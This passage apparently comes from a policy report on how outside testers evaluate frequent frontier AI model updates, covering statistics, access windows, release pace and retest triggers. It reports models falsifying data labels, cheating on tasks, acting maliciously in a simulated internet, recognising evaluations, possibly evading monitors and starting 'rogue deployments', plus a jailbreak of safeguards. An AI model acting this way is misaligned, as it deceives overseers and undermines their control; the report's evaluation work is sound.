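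Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 0.50 and 0.55, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. The calculation is 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 attempts per version. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many.

It is much more efficient to give both versions the same tasks. A task that both versions solve, or that both fail, is no help in deciding which is better, so only the disagreements count. If d is the share of tasks on which they disagree and δ is the difference between their success rates, the number of tasks needed is:

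n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² ÷ δ²

If the two versions get different results on 20% of tasks (d = 0.20) and the update's success rate is 5 percentage points higher (δ = 0.05), the tester needs about 625 tasks. The tester would expect different results on 125 of them, with the update alone solving about 78 and the old version alone solving about 47. If the results differed on 40% of tasks, the tester would need about 1,250 tasks.

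This method requires the same access to both versions, which testers don't always have. When Apollo measured how often GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be in a test, Apollo had to compare the model with GPT-5.5 because it could not see the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the version in between.

When two models are tested on the same tasks, their published margins of error can overstate the uncertainty in comparing them. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to almost six hours, which includes its estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. But much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affected both models in similar ways. Even so, the comparison doesn't prove that the 25-minute gain was real.

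Most sets of agent tasks are far too small to detect a five-point change. METR used 170 tasks, enough to detect a difference of about 10 points if the versions disagree on 20% of them. METR's suite is probably less sensitive, because it includes very short tasks that are mainly useful for models from before 2023. US AISI used 40 tasks to test hacking. At the same rate of disagreement, the difference would have to be about 19 points to be detected, which means nearly every disagreement would have to favour the same version. NIST therefore warned that smaller differences between o1 and the other models might fall within the margins of error.

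Repeating each of the 40 tasks ten times gives the tester a more accurate success rate for each one, but the other version might still have scored higher on a different 40.

### Why long tasks are the hardest to repeat

Testers can collect large samples when each run is short. In its three days with GPT-6 Astra, Apollo ran a simulated research task 10,000 times and found that the model falsified data labels in 17 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. About 20 runs of each model would probably have been enough to reveal the improvement, but the larger sample showed that GPT-6 Astra still falsified labels on rare occasions. A tester who ran the new model only 100 times would most likely have seen no falsification.

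Testers with a short access window can run long agent tasks only a few times. When OpenAI's own experts asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a web browser, the model took 29 hours to produce its first working attack. The experts then found that the target lacked some of the protections in the official release, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. A tester with three days could fit in two 29-hour attempts, one after the other.

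Running attempts in parallel saves time but not money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution to Zero Energy, UK AISI's simulated corporate network, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 1,560 runs would cost about $260,000, and finishing them in four days would require about 260 copies of the network running continuously. The older model was slower and more expensive, so its half of the comparison would cost about $670,000.

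A government could conceivably pay that. But a tester would also need hundreds of different networks to draw general conclusions about hacking, and UK AISI spent five months building this one. METR also has too few long tasks. It had two that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each, including three by an early checkpoint. Five failures out of five are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45%.

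Deeper access can reduce the number of runs needed for some tests. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word doesn't have to estimate it from repeated answers. This works well for multiple-choice questions. It probably helps much less with a 15-hour attack, where success depends on thousands of decisions and on how the network responds.

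### When an approximate answer is enough

A short test can still answer a question if the result is far from the danger level. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assessed whether OpenAI's models might become able to automate AI research or survive independently of humans within six months, and concluded that the risk was low. It judged that even a time horizon of 20 hours would be too low for either, and the model's estimated horizon was under three hours. Counting cheating as success and removing the faulty tasks raised the estimate to only about 5 hours 15 minutes, with the top of the confidence interval at 17.4 hours.

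METR's conclusion also depended on assurances from OpenAI, whose model it was testing. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had shared any technique it knew would drastically improve performance. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them, which seems reasonable for a two-week assessment.

The same approach was less conclusive for GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later. Even when all cheating counted as failure, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. METR still did not believe the model could fully automate AI research, but it based that judgement partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI.

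Short tests are generally better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't, because one success proves an ability, while a failure may mean only that the tester used the wrong prompt or stopped too soon. METR found in 2024 that o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had tested, but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

### Early builds and final builds

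Starting earlier gives testers more time but makes it more likely that the model will change before release. Apollo had three days with a near-final build of GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio had 19 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, but most of that time came before or during OpenAI's changes to the model. In 2024, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 than the one OpenAI released.

A result from an early build can still be useful. If developers make only a few small corrections in training after the test, the released model's knowledge of chemistry or hacking will probably be much the same. Refusals and honesty are less predictable because developers often work on them until shortly before launch. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research, which is the kind of behaviour most likely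 to differ in the released version.

Safeguard tests have an additional problem, because a test that finds a flaw gives the developer a reason to change the system. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and UK AISI was unable "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI replied that its external red-teaming had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak.

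This is decent evidence that OpenAI had fixed the known attacks. It is weaker evidence about unknown ones, since UK AISI might have found another jailbreak with six more hours of testing. Transformer argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is a little harsh if independent people did the red-teaming, but outsiders could not check how good the red-teaming was.

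SecureBio had a better arrangement with GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI sent its updated launch candidates a week before SecureBio's final report. SecureBio could confirm that the refusals had returned, and it needed little time to do so because a rise from 2.1% to 100% would be obvious after a dozen prompts. A change of a few points would have been much harder to detect. On a set of 100 tasks, a tester comparing the early and final builds could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, again assuming that the builds disagreed on 20% of tasks.

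Testers can do the slow work on an early build and save quick checks for the final one. METR did some of this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using failed runs from an early checkpoint to find faulty tasks. But the approach works only if the developer provides the final build a few days before launch and stops changing it. OpenAI told METR that a checkpoint was final, and one day later METR learned that it had a bug.

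### Whether reused tests and automation are enough

The best argument for short windows is that testers rarely start from nothing. A team that tested the last version already has the tasks, the software and the old scores, and automated tests can run overnight. Souly and colleagues used the same methods on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot, which made the models easier to compare. In its internal testing of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI similarly repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and used automated attackers to look for new ones. Brundage and colleagues, who favour much deeper outside audits, also want testers to automate their procedures wherever feasible.

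This argument is fairly convincing for an update that changes little. A few days of familiar tests would probably reveal a large change in any ability they cover. They are much less likely to reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for.

Testers who only repeat their existing tests can miss harmful behavior. When UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, its existing tests of whether a model would sabotage AI safety research found no sabotage. The institute also wrote a new test, prompted by recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, and in that test GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions over a simulated internet.

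Existing tests also become less informative over time. Before or during its work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired two hacking tests and two tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had nearly reached the maximum score. It retired a protein test partly because the name of one setting included "single_true", which some checkpoints used to work out how many correct answers to expect. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public hacking test, but OpenAI suspected that the model already knew some of the flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that. Someone has to read transcripts to notice such problems, and replacing a test takes longer than running it.

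Test results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it may be being tested. GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the limited window, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". It had raised a similar concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. Running the same scenarios more times would not have helped. With more time, Apollo could have built more realistic scenarios, but it's unclear whether the model would have recognised those as tests too.

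Testers cannot answer some questions even in a long window. METR worried that OpenAI's training might teach future models to evade the company's monitors, in which case a fall in observed misbehaviour would be a bad sign. It called this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" because a tester would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which an extra month with the finished model would not provide.

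## How frequent releases outpace reassessment

A tester who finishes with one version soon has to start on the next. Since August 2025, OpenAI has released a new main model about every two months and a named model of some kind about every month. If five developers each released eight updates a year, four teams would be enough for one team to spend a month testing each update in one risk area. That calculation leaves out that releases come in clusters, tests become less useful over time, and companies withdraw the older versions that testers need for comparison.

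### How often the companies release

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *Changelog*, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* and the Google documents collected in *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026). Most of the OpenAI dates are when software developers could first use a model, which was sometimes shortly after its first launch.

| Series | Releases | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
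| OpenAI, main models | GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar 2026), GPT-5.5 (24 Apr), GPT-5.6 (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sept), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | 98, 28, 84, 50, 76, 56, 75 |
| Anthropic, main models | Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026), Fable 5 (9 June), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Opus 5 (24 July), Fable 5.1 (1 Sept), Opus 5.5 (22 Sept) | 12, 21, 24, 39, 21 |
| Google, Flash models | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13 Aug 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 Sept) | 20 |

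OpenAI's releases came 67 days apart on average. Including its coding, smaller and higher-compute versions gives 17 launch dates over the same period, or one every 29 days. That count excludes chat-only versions and specialised models for voice, images, biology and hacking. The pace was also uneven earlier in 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 two days apart in April, then GPT-5 almost four months later.

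GPT-6 Sol was the newest version for only a week. OpenAI released it on 22 September 2026 and released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol processed images and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI also offers a model name, "chat-latest", that points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and it changed the model behind that name four times between May and October.

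Anthropic's releases come closer together, 23 days apart on average, but they are spread across several lines of models. Within the Opus line, new versions came 57 and 60 days apart, and Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after 84 days. techdevnotes' *claude docs*, which tracks Anthropic's documentation, suggests that Sonnet 5.5 appeared around 29 September, three months after Sonnet 5. By early December, Anthropic was also selling *Claude Fable 5.2*, at a lower price than 5.1. In 2025, Opus 4.1 had followed Opus 4 after two to three months, so each line has sped up only somewhat, and much of the pressure on testers comes from the number of lines.

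Google's releases have been less evenly spaced. Gemini 3 came out eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, but Gemini 3.8 Flash came out less than three weeks after 3.7 Flash.

Testers rarely publish the dates needed to compare how long their work takes with these intervals. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appeared 15 days after METR received its first checkpoint. For GPT-6.2 Astra, UK AISI took 21 days from the start of its cyber tests to publication, and SecureBio took 37 days from first access. All three periods were shorter than OpenAI's average gap between main models. But SecureBio's 37 days exceeded the average gap between named releases, and in that time OpenAI also launched GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Cyber (a hacking model), and GPT-6 Rosalind (a biology model that SecureBio might well have wanted to test).

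Results can also arrive after customers have switched to a newer model. UK AISI published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra 89 days after that model was released and two weeks after its successor was released.

### A simple model of testing capacity

A rough formula for the yearly workload is:

team-weeks = developers × releases per developer per year × team-weeks per assessment

If five developers each make eight releases a year and each assessment takes a team four weeks, assessing every release takes 5 × 8 × 4 = 160 team-weeks. If a team works 46 weeks a year, that requires about three and a half teams.

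| Releases per developer | Weeks per assessment | Team-weeks | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 160 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 40 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 4 | 320 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 1 | 80 | 1.7 |
| 12.5 (OpenAI's pace for named releases) | 4 | 250 | 5.4 |

If releases double and staffing stays the same, each assessment gets two weeks instead of four. Cutting each assessment to one week would let a single team cover all 40 releases, but the team would have to give up most of the slow work, such as writing new tests. Assessment time may already be shrinking. Some testers say they now get days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

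The formula understates the peak workload because it spreads the work evenly over the year. Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra came out on the first three days of September 2026. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 about a week later. If testers had spent the four weeks before each launch on that model, six tests would have been under way on 1 September and two more would have been starting. That would have required eight teams, more than twice the yearly average.

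It also assumes that one team can test everything, but few teams are equally good at hacking, virology, deception and safeguards. Separate teams for those four areas would raise the total from three and a half to 14, or 70 people if each team had five.

UK AISI, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, could perhaps manage that if most of its staff gave up other research. The American centre could not, because its $10 million a year would come to about $143,000 for each of the 70 people, before any spending on computing. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 frontier systems studied in two years, or about 15 a year, well below the model's 40 releases a year. The institute might have been able to study more, since the number also depends on what companies offer and on its other research.

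More staff would not remove every bottleneck. Axios reports that several testers often have to share one connection to a model and quickly reach its usage cap. Hiring another team would then leave each team with less access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows are short and access is limited because the arrangement is voluntary and testers have to stay on good terms with the companies.

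Good tests are also expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, a testing company run by Chris Canal, to build a harder hacking test using serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws at $100,000 each would use a tenth of the American centre's annual budget.

### What automation has changed

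Automation has made simple tests very quick to repeat. Facchini sent 194,400 questions to six models over two days in October 2026. Running one set of 5,400 questions on Claude Fable 5.1 took just over an hour. A tester with questions like these could check every named release, and probably most unnamed ones.

But those questions needed only one-line answers, which software could score. Automation saves less when a test takes a model 15 hours or someone has to work out whether the model cheated. Suppose running the tests takes one week of a four-week assessment, and interpreting results and fixing faulty tasks take the other three. Cutting the running time to zero would then reduce the yearly workload only from 160 team-weeks to 120.

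Better models also create work by making old tests too easy. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Replacing old tests is slow. UK AISI took five months to build one test, Zero Energy. If one team built two such tests a year, that would add about 44 team-weeks of work and raise the number of teams needed from three and a half to almost four and a half, without covering any more releases.

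Jake Taylor, who established the US centre and now runs an AI company, argues that AI systems' abilities are growing faster than the ability to check them. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he proposes public, standardised testing tools, which would save each team from building its own connections and scoring software. But models may end up being trained on public test questions. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that this could be the reason if every model scores 95%.

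### How small changes add up

Testers who can't examine every update need a way to decide which ones to skip. They could retest whenever a score changes by a set amount, but whether an update reaches that threshold depends on which earlier version they compare it with.

Suppose outsiders tested Model 10 when it scored 50% on a hacking benchmark, and a rule requires a new test after a 10-point change. Each of the next four updates adds 4 points.

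| Version | Score | Change from previous version | Change from Model 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (tested) | 50% | – | – |
| 10.1 | 54% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 10.2 | 58% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 10.3 | 62% | 4 points | 12 points |
| 10.4 | 66% | 4 points | 16 points |

If the developer compares each version only with its predecessor, the rule never requires a test, even though the model has moved 16 points since its last outside test. If the developer instead compares each version with Model 10, the last one tested, the third update triggers a new test. Version 10.3 then becomes the baseline for 10.4.

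Accumulated change since the last tested version is also easier to detect than the change between neighbouring versions. If two versions get different results on 20% of tasks, a tester needs about 980 shared tasks to detect a 4-point difference reliably, but only about 60 to detect a 16-point one. Versions that far apart would probably disagree more often, but even at 30% disagreement, about 90 tasks would be enough. Comparisons between neighbouring versions could therefore find no significant change at any step and miss a large overall change.

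A retesting trigger based on a fixed percentage-point gain works badly near the top of a benchmark's scale. A rise in the success rate from 92% to 99% is only 7 points and would not trigger a test. But if an attack requires ten such steps in a row, and each succeeds independently, the chance of completing it rises from 43% to 90%. The failure rate is a better basis for the trigger on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered.

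It can also be unclear which previously tested model an update should be compared with. Anthropic called Opus 5 a "step-change improvement" over Opus 4.8 in its release notes, but told users of its app that it came close to Fable 5 at half the price. Opus 5 therefore looks like a big change from Opus 4.8 but no advance on Fable 5. Comparing it with Fable 5 makes sense for checking whether it has abilities new to Anthropic's models. The comparison makes less sense for assessing safeguards, which may differ between the two, or attacks that become practical only at a lower price.

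### When the last tested version is no longer available

Companies eventually stop offering the older versions that testers need for comparison. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. Outsiders had tested all three before release. Customers who request any of them now get an error, but researchers can apply to Anthropic for continued access. The company has also promised to keep its models' weights for as long as it exists, so testers could keep using these three as baselines if Anthropic let them.

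Without access to the earlier model, a tester has only its old scores. These are safe to use if the tasks, software and limits haven't changed, but testers change them often, and the effect can be large. After US AISI changed its set-up in 2024, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on one task fell from 47% to 3%. A tester who compared a new model's score under the new set-up with the old 47% would have badly underestimated the new model.

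If testers plan ahead, they can use a third version to compare Model 10 with Model 11 after Model 10 becomes unavailable. While Model 10 is still available, they run it and Model 10.3 on the same tasks. Later they run 10.3 alongside Model 11 and add the two differences together. Each additional comparison increases the uncertainty. If each has a standard error of 4 points and the errors are independent, the combined standard error is 5.7 points for two comparisons and 6.9 for three, which would make a 10-point trigger much less reliable. Keeping the old model available to a few approved testers would avoid the problem, at some cost to the developer.

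### How a fairness audit went out of date

A model can also change while customers are still using it under the same name. Facchini, at the Technical University of Munich, repeated one audit over 13 months to find out how long its results stayed valid. In the audit, models played a venture capital investor deciding whether to fund a start-up and how much to invest. The first two parts of the study used one business pitch and the third used six. For each pitch, only the founder's details changed. The names suggested a gender and one of six origins, and the universities were either elite, such as Harvard and Oxford, or less prestigious.

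In September 2025, Facchini audited GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Large. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the service Facchini had used no longer offered DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name.

Facchini sent GPT-4.1 the same prompts. It still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally a small effect). An advantage for founders with French names had fallen from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of all nine measured effects found a significant change, although no single effect was significant under the strictest test. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, the advantage for elite universities was almost unchanged, at 0.38.

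The cause is unclear. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. But Facchini's software had not recorded which model answered in 2025, so the model may also have been replaced without notice.

The study then compared the 2025 models with their successors, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and added Claude Fable 5.1. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run on the original pitch. Across six different pitches, the advantage was statistically significant in 33 of 36 model-pitch combinations, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

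However, the form of the bias changed. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders about 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them about €9,000 more. An auditor who remeasured only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

Customers can't count on much warning of such changes. The companies' stated notice periods for withdrawing a model ranged from none to six months, and none of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months' notice but gave three for models in the study. Google announced in a changelog that it was sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash when it began doing so. By contrast, a bias audit of hiring software in New York City is valid for up to a year.

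The study is limited because it used one task, repeated it only once per model, and Facchini developed most of the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. The evidence is strong that old models disappear and their successors behave differently, but weaker that GPT-4.1 changed under the same name.

### What the audit implies for dangerous abilities

A change in settings or infrastructure might easily shift a model's preference for Oxford graduates, but it is unlikely to teach the model to break into networks. Most hacking tests are also too small to detect a shift as modest as GPT-4.1's. The study is therefore more relevant to refusals and behaviour, which depend more on settings and filters, than to hacking ability. Anthropic, for example, put Fable 5 back on sale in July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights. Safeguard tests from June would have needed repeating,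 but tests of the model's underlying knowledge would not.

The DeepSeek result is also a warning against repeating one narrow test of a model's abilities. A tester who only rechecks how well a model writes malicious code, for example, can miss that the danger now comes from its ability to direct a long attack.

Outdated results about abilities also tend to underestimate the newer model. Biases in the study grew in some models and shrank in others, but successive models mostly get better at difficult tasks. If a model can carry out an attack, its successor probably can too, as long as the safeguards are equally weak. A finding that a model can't carry out an attack is much more likely to be wrong after an update, and developers rely on such findings when they decide that a release is safe.

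Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and they want the findings to lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. If a customer had tested GPT-6 Sol's image handling on launch day, OpenAI's fix would have made the results out of date three days later.

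## Proposals to match outside access to the size of the update

Testing each of the 40 updates in the earlier example for four weeks would take 160 team-weeks a year. Several proposals would reduce that by giving small updates a light test and saving long tests for large changes. Testers and developers have tried some parts of these proposals separately, but nobody seems to have combined them into one procedure. The main difficulty is judging how big an update is before anyone has tested it.

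### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| | Level 1 (black-box) | Level 2 (grey-box) | Level 3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk new models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes, especially if the launch depends on the results |
| Access to the model | Answers, written reasoning, training checkpoints, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | Training on the tester's own data, probabilities of possible next words, the filters' responses | All internals, choice of training objective, direct access to the filters |
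| Information | Standing instructions, tools, dangerous topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, assertions about internal tests | Detailed settings and the methods behind internal tests | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The level of access varies because deeper access helps testers find more problems but also exposes more sensitive information. A tester who can train the model may bring out abilities that prompting misses. But word probabilities can reveal details of the model's design, and a leaked list of weaknesses in the filters would help attackers. The company also needs staff to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think a basic check for obvious flaws may be enough for a minor update, while a step change can justify the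 extra risk and effort.

They consider Level 2 clearly within the companies' reach. Level 3 is more speculative because they knew of no outside tester that had tried white-box access to a closed model.

The time requirements are less helpful for frequent updates. The paper describes Level 1 as giving testers "minimal time", but its table gives Level 1 the same 20 business days as Level 2, in line with the EU code. A developer that updates its model monthly would barely finish one test before the next was due. The levels therefore reduce what the company must disclose much more than they reduce the tester's work.

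Companies can mix levels under the paper's proposal, for instance by giving word probabilities to a tester who has little time. A week of Level 2 access might suit a small update well, though testers usually need extra time to use extra access.

### Checking claims as often as they change

Brundage and colleagues would set the timing of checks by how quickly the thing in question changes:

- **Yearly or half-yearly:** governance, safety culture, security, and the rules for approving a release.
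- **After an event:** training runs, new releases, further training and serious incidents.
- **Continuously, using software:** the model's responses, its settings and how people use it.

A company might claim that two senior staff must approve every launch, that its newest model can't break into a well-defended network, and that its filter blocks 99% of questions about weapons. An auditor could check the approval rule twice a year, the model's hacking ability at each release, and the filter every day. A small update would then require the auditor to recheck the model's hacking ability, but not to repeat interviews about who approves launches.

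Each certificate would state the model version, safeguards and form of release it covered, and which changes would require another review. Brundage and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if the organisation changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how much an AI model's abilities must change to require another review.

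Of these proposals, slower, regular checks have been tried most thoroughly. METR (2025) planned regular assessments of whole companies instead of single models, and the first covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October.

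These assessments help judge a company's general precautions, but they do not replace testing updates. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 during the first one, and a half-yearly assessment may not reveal which release introduced a problem. Participation was also voluntary, and a company could withdraw without the public being told.

Continuous checks by outsiders have been tested less. Facchini's repeated questioning of GPT-4.1 was similar, but it measured bias in funding decisions and was done only a few times.

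### What a light test needs

A light test works only if the tester can start quickly. Brundage and colleagues want companies to warn auditors of upcoming changes, which would give them time to reserve staff and prepare their software. The published government agreements don't set a notice period, so the developer decides how much notice to give.

The tester also needs a short account of what has changed. METR has developed something close to this with OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a new "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and OpenAI answered a similar list for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Besides the assurances described earlier, OpenAI told METR that:

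- the model's abilities were in line with the increase in training computation
- training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work
- the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to key parts of an earlier questionnaire. This format suits frequent releases because the tester can concentrate on the answers that have changed. But a developer can report only the changes it knows about. For example, OpenAI could not have reported GPT-4o's flattery because it hadn't recognised the problem.

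The next option is a fixed set of tests that the tester runs on every update. METR did this when it compared GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with GPT-5, using an automated monitor to read some of the transcripts. The monitor had caught 95% of known examples of cheating and 79% of artificial examples of a model deliberately underperforming. With those detection rates, a light test can take much less staff time, but staff still need to read some transcripts themselves.

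A fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy. METR estimated the limit of its own set by combining the best result any model had achieved on each task, which gave a time horizon of about 10 hours. Seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 11 hours on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, even when cheating counted as failure. Testers would need to keep adding harder tasks and run them on older models too, so that results remain comparable.

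Charnock and colleagues want outsiders to keep access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that others can repeat the results, but they don't list this under any of their three access levels. Anthropic's access programme for researchers offers a version of this for some retired models.

The last part is a rule for moving from a light test to a full one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the company's own testing similarly. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said that automated tests could keep up with frequent improvements while experts continued to do "deep dives". No published agreement seems to give an outside tester the right to demand a deep dive because of a worrying result.

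### A small update that turns out not to be small

Suppose an outside tester fully tested Model 12 in January, and the developer now plans to release Model 12.3, which it considers a minor update. The developer and the tester have agreed on a light test that includes 200 private hacking tasks, which the tester runs on both models. If the update solves at least ten more tasks than Model 12, a gain of 5 percentage points, the developer must delay the launch for a full hacking test.

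| Business day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer announces a launch on day 15 and sends a change report. It lists extra training on long office tasks, no new tools, and a one-point gain on a hacking benchmark since Model 12.2. |
| 2–4 | The tester asks about the total gain since Model 12, which is four points. It also checks that Model 12 still works with its software. |
| 5 | The developer supplies the launch candidate, with and without safeguards. |
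| 6–7 | The tester runs its fixed tests on both models. |
| 8–9 | Staff read the attempts at tasks where the results differ. Model 12.3 alone solved 32 hacking tasks, but it cheated on three. |
| 10 | The final count is 29 tasks solved only by Model 12.3 and 13 solved only by Model 12. The net gain is 16 tasks, or 8 points, which triggers the full hacking test. Biology and behaviour results have barely changed. |
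| 11–18 | The developer provides Level 2 access. The tester improves its prompts, trains the model on hacking examples and prepares longer attacks. |
| 19–26 | Model 12.3 breaks into seven of ten simulated networks. Model 12 breaks into one. |
| 27 | The tester reports that Model 12.3 is much better at keeping track of a long attack, probably because of its training on office tasks. |
| 28–30 | The developer tightens its cyber filter, and the tester tries to bypass the new version. |
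| 31 | The developer releases Model 12.3, 16 business days late. |

The trigger is deliberately sensitive. If the two models were equally good but got different results on 20% of tasks, chance would produce a net gain of ten or more tasks about one time in 15. Over 40 updates with no real change, the tester could therefore expect two or three false alarms from the hacking tasks alone. A real gain of 8 percentage points would set off the full test about 85% of the time. A false alarm takes up several weeks of the developer's time, but a higher trigger would miss more real improvements.

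The delay creates another problem if the developer updates monthly, because Model 12.4 might be ready by day 31. The developer could abandon Model 12.3 and submit Model 12.4 instead, but the tester would then have to repeat some of its work.

### Who decides that an update is minor

In this example, the developer's label did little harm because even a minor update got a light test and the tester had a fixed trigger. Charnock and colleagues let companies choose the access level and don't define a "minor" update. A company might in good faith choose Level 1 for a model that turns out to need Level 2. OpenAI had expected even the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users to be "fairly subtle".

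METR concluded that "incremental development" beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain severe risks. It defined incremental development as an improvement no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5, without important changes to the model's architecture or what the model could access. But a tester has to measure an update's improvement to know whether it meets this definition. METR acknowledged the circularity and said it would define future predictions by inputs, such as calendar time or increases in computation.

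When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tried to estimate an upper limit on OpenAI's progress over the next six months. It estimated past growth rates, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had similarly capable models internally 60 days earlier, and used the top end of the resulting range. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR considered even 20 hours too low to pose the risks in question. One assessment could cover several updates, as long as OpenAI made no exceptional breakthrough or unusually large increase in computation. GPT-5.6 Sol's June score was below the April limit, but the score was unreliable and supports the forecast only weakly.

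Stelling and colleagues also favour triggers that don't depend on the developer's impression of an update. They gave one company 0% for its commitment on how often to test, because it promised to retest before "major updates" without giving specific intervals. They recommend basing retests on both a fixed period and the change in effective training compute. The fixed period is important because a compute trigger alone could miss some updates. OpenAI noted in 2025 that it can sometimes improve models without major new training runs. Both triggers together could still miss a small but dangerous round of training soon after a full test.

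Random selection would help catch such cases. Brundage and colleagues propose random checks of logs and development records to find information that a company has withheld. Testers could apply the same idea to updates by fully testing one in five at random, whatever the developer calls them. For 40 updates a year, a one-week light test of each would take 40 team-weeks, and four-week full tests of eight would take another 32. The total of 72 is less than half the 160 team-weeks needed to test every update fully, though any full tests that the light ones trigger would add to it.

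Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, the eight random tests would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million a year. The large developers could afford this, but it would take a quarter to a half of the American centre's $10 million budget.

Random testing would still miss any one dangerous update four times out of five, leaving only the light test to catch it. Its main value is in showing how often developers misjudge their updates, though that would take time. If all eight tests in the first year found nothing important, the true rate of misjudged updates could still be as high as about 31%, at the 95% confidence level. After three years and 24 clean tests, the upper limit would be about 12%.

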